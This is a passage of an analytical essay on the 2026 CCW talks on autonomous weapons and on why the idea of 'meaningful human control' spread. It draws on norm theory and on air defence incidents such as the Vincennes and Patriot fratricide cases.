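Russia's objection to the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers, including the ICRC and the campaign groups, have no vote but had supplied much of the text's content. Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda and threw the five-day meeting into disarray.

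JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They had majority support for a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states would have supported a one-year deadline. The United States preferred voluntary norms. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots announced its latest count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

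Løvold's newsletter is the only detailed account of how the wording then changed. It has a clear point of view, but its account of the final result matches the official outcome and the news reports. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". "Consider and formulate" was the language of the 2023 mandate, so it would have given the group much the same task again.

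Delegations also argued about whether a protocol would create new law. One version would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" existing rules and developed new ones only "where necessary". If a protocol merely codified existing law, Russia could say that nothing had changed. One compromise, proposed on Friday afternoon, was a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

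The text became weaker in stages during the night:

- The "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol".
- The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol".
- The presumption disappeared, which left "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
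- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions that were dropped in the last stage. Løvold reports talk in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow permitting negotiations of any kind.

States agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The group is to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and states will decide afterwards. Removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate was a striking concession, because the phrase appears in the CCW's full title. Without it, a state can propose an instrument made up entirely of good practices and still be within the mandate.

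### A step towards rules or an empty agreement

JURIST reports that the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In the same account, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase it had usually avoided. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) also called the agreement watered down and attributed this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

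The Swiss have a point about the task, because the group had been collecting elements *of* an instrument since 2023 and now has to write the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, whereas the 2026 mandate leaves the legal form open. The same openness kept the previous three years of work from leading to a treaty.

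The critics are right about the decision itself, which does not oblige any government to accept a rule on human control, but "empty" goes too far as a description of the whole process. A government that tries to remove control from the September elements will have to reject something it accepted in 2026. That gives supporters some leverage in 2027, though only a limited amount, because states showed in the September week how quickly they can reopen wording that had seemed settled.

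### The General Assembly as another route

The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote and includes all UN members, even those outside the CCW. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. In the first, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force. "Role" is even less specific than the 2016 term "involvement", and the request for views did not commit governments to any standard of control.

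The second resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, where In den Bosch briefed delegates on the rolling text. He told them that a binding instrument, which the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president wanted, went beyond his mandate. The Assembly could give someone else a mandate for one, but it had so far used its resolutions mainly to encourage the work in Geneva.

American support has meanwhile declined. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, a broader subject than autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a similar resolution in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, because it feared a first step towards global governance of the technology. The resolution passed and provided for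 a three-day meeting of states in 2026.

SIPRI observes that policymakers have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023. This attention could help address a gap in the CCW text, because talks on military AI can cover software that recommends targets to an officer, while the CCW's definition covers only weapons that engage targets themselves. It could also leave less time for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

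There is a precedent for moving a blocked text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the treaty's supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. That text was a finished treaty, while supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have a set of elements that they had to weaken to win Russian and American consent. In New York they would first have to decide whether to restore what they gave up, and they would also have to persuade governments that still prefer Geneva. Britain told the preparatory meeting in September that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject, and Russia said that discussing it anywhere else would be counterproductive.

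## Explanations of why the concept spread

There are four main explanations for why the concept of meaningful human control spread. Campaigners may have persuaded governments, the phrase may have been vague enough for opposing sides to use, a requirement for human control may have been easier to accept than a ban on autonomous weapons, or armed forces may already have set the standard through the weapons they use. Any explanation has to be consistent with the documents in the table.

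| Document | Wording | What people must control or judge | Legal force | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The use of force | Department policy | US Department of Defense |
| Article 36's paper, 2013 | "Meaningful human control" | Individual attacks | None | Article 36; allies took up the phrase but often dropped "individual attacks" |
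| African Commission's declaration, 2015 | "Meaningful human control" | Machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force | Official interpretation of the right to life | The Commission |
| CCW recommendations, 2016 | "Appropriate human involvement" | The use of lethal force | None | CCW states, by consensus |
| Dutch policy, 2016 | "Meaningful human control" | Weapons the Netherlands deploys | National policy | The Netherlands |
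| Guiding Principles, 2019 | "Human-machine interaction" | The potential use of a weapon | None | CCW states, by consensus |
| Key Elements, 2019 | "Meaningful human control" | The use of force | None | Stop Killer Robots |
| ICRC recommendations, 2021 | "Human judgement and control", as a purpose of limits on use | A specific attack | None | The ICRC; the UN Secretary-General joined a similar appeal in 2023 |
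| Expert group's report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Lawful use of a weapon | None | CCW states, by consensus |

The word "meaningful" appears only in documents that one organisation or government could adopt alone. CCW states chose other words whenever they needed consensus. Control over each attack, the most demanding part of Article 36's proposal, reappears only in the ICRC's recommendations. The general idea that people must keep some role in the use of force spread most widely.

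### Campaign networks

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), described how campaigners in different countries work together to influence governments. They share information, embarrass governments that refuse to act, and present a problem in terms that make people care about it, which political scientists call "framing". In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some states to adopt it. Once about a third of states have done so, many others follow in a "cascade", partly to be seen as respectable. Eventually, states take the norm for granted.

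Charli Carpenter, whose book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) covers the campaign against autonomous weapons, asked why campaigners take up some problems and ignore others. She argues that the choice depends largely on a few well-connected organisations that act as gatekeepers. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC have this role in disarmament. Their support for work on small arms led to talks on new rules, while depleted uranium, which they neglected, never reached that stage.

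If this explanation is right, governments should have started paying attention soon after a gatekeeper took up autonomous weapons, and they did. ICRAC had asked for talks since 2009 but mainly reached academics and other experts. Human Rights Watch published its first report on the subject in November 2012, and a year later the CCW agreed to hold talks.

Gatekeepers are a better explanation for why states discussed autonomous weapons than for why so many used the phrase "meaningful human control", because the phrase came from a small organisation, Article 36. Human Rights Watch helped by adopting the phrase in 2013 in place of its older language about the "loop". Personal connections probably helped too, since Richard Moyes of Article 36 took part in expert meetings at both UNIDIR and SIPRI. But the ICRC, the other gatekeeper, asked what the phrase meant and usually left out "meaningful".

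The predicted cascade has also not happened. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 states, and more than that were open to negotiations by late 2026, but a state can be willing to negotiate without adopting a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink also thought it mattered which states were in the first third, because a norm on weapons achieves little without the countries that make the weapons.

Earlier campaigns had influential governments on their side from the start. Sweden and France led on blinding lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. No such leader had emerged on autonomous weapons by 2020, when Canada and Norway were still fairly quiet. Canada still did not appear to be leading in September 2026, when it wanted states to be free to choose among the expert group's measures of control.

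### Useful vagueness

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, suggested that the vagueness of the phrase, which most critics treated as a defect, might be a strength. She imagined three states that all support the principle. One thinks a person must approve every action a weapon takes, another thinks it is enough that an operator can veto them, and the third thinks the original programming is enough. They can all accept the same wording and argue about its meaning later. Crootof, a legal scholar, pointed out that international law often develops this way. For example, states agreed that everyone has a right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment.

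Like UNIDIR, Crootof pointed to the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering, which settle extreme cases but leave others open to disagreement. For example, when campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that this was not true of "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. Crootof expected a rule on human control to become more definite in the same way, as states applied it in their legal reviews of new weapons.

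But Crootof did not think states should be free to interpret the phrase as they liked. She argued that the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions should serve as a "floor", so that no definition of control could put soldiers and civilians at greater risk. Suppose a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a crew. The crew may be better able to call off the attack at the last moment, but the guided munition keeps them out of danger and, because it is more accurate, may need less explosive force and harm fewer civilians. A definition that ruled out the munition for lack of control would not meet Crootof's standard.

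This limit makes sense when people know which option is safer. A military can test how often a guided munition hits the building someone has chosen. Estimating the harm from a weapon that will select its own targets over the next six hours is much harder. It requires knowing what matches the target profile and who is in the area, which is also the information Article 36 wanted commanders to have.

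The main opponents never accepted the phrase "meaningful human control", so its vagueness doesn't explain its spread very well. France and India complained that it was vague, and the United States called it "divisive". They had some reason to be wary, since campaigners could later insist on their own reading of it.

Crootof's argument fits the substitutes for "meaningful human control" much better than it fits the phrase itself. Nobody had campaigned for "appropriate human involvement" or "human-machine interaction", and each government could read its own policy into them. In 2026, Greece and Britain likewise accepted "control and human judgment" but interpreted it quite differently.

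### A requirement instead of a ban

Campaigners often argued that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers. The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer warned in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this argument would make the weapons acceptable once people believed they could tell the difference. They recommended putting human dignity first, because even with better sensors, a machine would still be selecting people to kill.

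Rosert and Sauer also compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, looking at how campaigners described each weapon, whom they mobilised and which forum they used. The earlier campaigns could simply say that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. The campaign against landmines also had photographs of people who had lost limbs, and figures from field hospitals. Autonomous weapons don't cause a characteristic injury, and from the outside they may look just like remotely operated ones. Like Boulanin, Rosert and Sauer regarded autonomy as a function that many weapons can have, which makes a ban hard to define. They therefore advised campaigners to ask for a positive obligation to keep weapons under human control.

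Both earlier campaigns in the comparison ended in a treaty, so the study cannot show whether a campaign with the same features might have failed. The two researchers acknowledged that they could not say which features mattered most. Sauer is a member of ICRAC, which is part of the campaign against autonomous weapons.

Still, much of what governments did fits their argument. In 2015 far more states expressed interest in meaningful human control than newly supported a ban, and the Dutch government later adopted the standard while rejecting a moratorium. By 2020, after seven years of campaigning, only about 30 CCW states supported a ban, but "human control" had become a common term in diplomacy, even among governments that did not want a ban.

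Governments took up the phrase in 2014 and 2015, but the campaign as a whole did not add a positive obligation to its demand for a ban until 2019. An easier legal demand therefore can't explain the early interest, although individual governments, such as the Dutch, could turn the phrase into a requirement of their own.

A requirement may also be easier to accept than a ban because compliance is easier to claim. A company making autonomous weapons that target people would have to stop if states banned them, but if states only required human control, it could add a screen and a stop button and argue that its weapons complied. Rosert and Sauer's advice may thus have helped the idea gain support without making it more likely to change what armies do.

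### Standards set by military practice

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, defined norms as standards of appropriateness and argued that they can emerge from the way armed forces develop and use weapons, as well as from diplomacy. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, objected that participants in the Geneva debate treat autonomous weapons as a future problem, although autonomous technologies are already part of weapons and have influenced how states think about human control.

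On this view, a software upgrade automates one more task, the crew gets used to doing less, and after a few more upgrades this seems normal. Governments will then tend to define acceptable control in a way that includes the weapons they already have.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, tested this on air defence systems, which many participants in the debate considered unproblematic. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states had operated: 11 short-range systems such as the Phalanx, 11 that defend a wider area, and 6 for stopping ballistic missiles. For each, they recorded which tasks were automated, how quickly it responded and how many targets it could track at once. They relied on public material, mostly from manufacturers, defence ministries, researchers and the press. Some of it was vague or promotional, and rules of engagement were often unavailable, so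 they described their entries as indicative.

Several of the short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode. An operator would have to notice a problem, understand it and stop the attack in that time. Bode and Watts concluded that the operator's role is now minimal but also impossibly complex. Operators mostly watch a machine work, which makes it hard to stay alert. If it makes a mistake, they suddenly have to question a process they no longer follow closely.

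### What happened in the air defence cases

Bode and Watts then studied three airliners that air defence systems had shot down and two friendly fire incidents. In these cases, human control failed in several ways, some of which had little to do with automation.

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had about four minutes between first seeing the aircraft on radar and deciding to fire. They thought it was a fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing, but had automatically changed the aircraft's tracking number without the captain knowing. The old number now belonged to an American plane that was landing on a carrier.

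The crew of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but a less automated ship. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The comparison partly supports Bode and Watts, because a complicated system made it harder for the *Vincennes* crew to understand what was happening. But the system's altitude reading was correct, and crew members misread it.

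In the second case, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Much less is known about the operators in this case. The launch vehicle seems to have operated without the separate command vehicle and radar that normally support it, so its crew may have had little means of recognising a civilian aircraft. Nobody has established how much of the attack was automated.

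In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran had just attacked bases housing American troops and expected retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had heard that cruise missiles were coming and mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to contact a superior for permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts considered it unclear whether the system was in automatic mode, though the Iranian account suggests that a person made the decision, in which case human control failed even with a human in the loop.

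The Patriot air defense system provides their best evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. These were 2 of the system's 11 engagements in the operation. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on Iraq's, which were the relevant threat. The Tornado did not respond to the system's electronic check for friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile.

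The army was so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode that it had cut crew training. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and did not know enough about its weaknesses to overrule it. The officer who made the decision was 22 and had only recently finished training. The case is close to Article 36's fire-button example.

### From common practice to an accepted norm

The cases show that people can have the final say over a weapon and still exercise little control. They do not show how common this is, because Bode and Watts chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Their report also has some connection to the debate it discusses, since it supports a treaty based on meaningful human control, the campaign group Drone Wars UK co-published it, and Moyes commented on a draft.

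A bigger problem is that Bode and Watts infer the norm from what armed forces do, and an army may tolerate a weakness in its air defences without thinking it appropriate. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy spent seven years studying what had gone wrong and redesigned parts of the Aegis display. After the friendly-fire incidents, Patriot crews needed permission from an air force authority before engaging. Bode and Watts reply that states kept adding automated functions without reconsidering whether this was wise. The criticism is fair, but it describes a military that wanted automation and tried to limit the damage, which is somewhat different from one that had accepted powerless operators as the proper standard.

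American law provides better evidence. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences such as the Patriot use lethal force, but nobody has defined what counts as one. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, thought the law had made very little difference to how the military developed and used such systems. In practice, he wrote, it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. Crootof had hoped that practice would give a vague standard more content, but here it seems to have reduced the standard to something the system already met.

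In the Geneva debate, both supporters and critics of a treaty have also used existing air defences as a guide to what the rules must allow. Horowitz and Scharre based their definition on weapons already in service, Docherty thought the Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to meet the campaign's standard, and Singapore cited air defence when it opposed a continuing duty to be able to intervene.

Military practice helps to explain what governments mean by control, but not why they began to talk about it. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, more than 30 years before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". If practice had been the only influence, diplomats would have had no reason to spend a night in August 2019 arguing over the words "human control".

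### Whether people can control AI-based weapons

Meaningful human control may be unachievable even though the concept has spread widely. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz gives three reasons for doubting that people can exercise morally meaningful control over lethal weapons that use artificial intelligence, even if a person remains part of the decision.

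One explanation for the concept's spread is the way people think when they work with computers. Moral decisions usually require slow, deliberate reasoning, but quick suggestions from a machine encourage fast, automatic judgments. People also tend to trust a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. Training could help, but regular software updates may change how the system behaves before its operators have learned to recognise its mistakes.

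Another reason is that operators may not know what a system's recommendation is based on. Schwarz cites an experiment in which a neural network appeared to distinguish wolves from dogs but was mostly responding to background snow, which tended to appear in the pictures of wolves. An officer who knows a commander's habits and prejudices may recognise a bad order, but an operator would find it much harder to recognise that a target recommendation depends on something like the snow.

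Her last reason is speed, since a machine may complete an attack before anyone can make a considered judgment about it.

Schwarz's argument is mainly conceptual, so it does not establish how often trained crews fail to exercise control or whether better displays would help. Article 36's limits on area and time partly address the argument, since a commander who sets them beforehand does not have to think faster than the weapon. However, they do not make up for not knowing what the weapon might mistake for a target.

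Schwarz still thinks the legal concept is useful, because it could preserve a minimum of human involvement and challenge the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. But if she is right about its limits, governments could adopt the phrase sincerely and still wrongly believe that their weapons meet it. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says "we comfort ourselves" with the human "in the loop", even though that person may not understand the situation well enough at the critical moment.

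### Why agreement on words did not produce binding rules

AUTONORMS (2020), a research project that Bode leads, observed that meaningful human control had become a shared concern, but that its practical definition was unsettled and states developing autonomous weapons opposed moves towards negotiating rules.

Enemark told the British parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that problems of terminology had often frustrated progress in Geneva. These problems took up a lot of time, but the events of 2026 suggest that they were not the main obstacle. The expert group agreed on wording in September, but Russia still opposed a mandate to negotiate in November because it did not think new rules were necessary.

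The blinding laser protocol is a useful comparison because it came out of the same forum under the same consensus rule. The United States first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then adopted a national policy against using them and became one of the ban's leading supporters. It also secured a narrower text than some other countries wanted, covering only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. On autonomous weapons, the United States changed its position only on the wording. It accepted the word "control" in September 2026, but in November it still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

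Many armed forces already depend on automated air defences, as they did not on blinding lasers, and expect further advantages from autonomy, so they also have more to lose from restrictions. They can endorse human control while giving up almost nothing, as long as each government decides for itself what the term requires.

Research on resistance to norms helps explain why a few states could hold out for so long. In *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change* (2016), Alan Bloomfield argued that defenders of the status quo often have an advantage. The CCW's consensus rule increases that advantage. Opponents could also resist without rejecting human control outright. Russia left the methods of control to each state, Britain defined autonomous weapons narrowly, and the United States offered a different standard.

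The CCW's members could in theory have voted, because consensus is a Geneva tradition that the convention does not strictly require. Supporters of negotiations had a majority by September 2026. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a vote would probably have produced a treaty without Russia or the United States.

### Whether states mean the same thing

States that say humans must control weapons may not be endorsing the same rule. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish the states that explicitly endorsed requiring meaningful human control from the larger group that only stressed the issue's importance. According to UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), the expert group's most contentious topics included what control means and how to put it into practice.

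*Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), by Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, distinguishes disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Disputes about application can strengthen a norm, because both sides accept it and are trying to work out what it requires, while disputes about validity are more likely to weaken it.

The Netherlands and Article 36 both accept meaningful human control as a standard but disagree about how to apply it. For years, the United States disputed that "control" was a valid standard. Russia is harder to classify because it accepts the principle but leaves each state to decide how to apply it.

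These governments therefore share only a narrow norm. Nearly all accept that people remain responsible for the use of weapons and that a weapon under no human control would be unacceptable. They do not agree that someone must judge each attack, or that a person must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

This could change if governments explain their standards in enough detail for others to compare them. Bode says many states have become "very invested" in spelling out the criteria for human control, including how designers can help operators understand and question a system's output. The case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would be a good test of those criteria, because governments that all support human control could still disagree about whether the crew had enough control.
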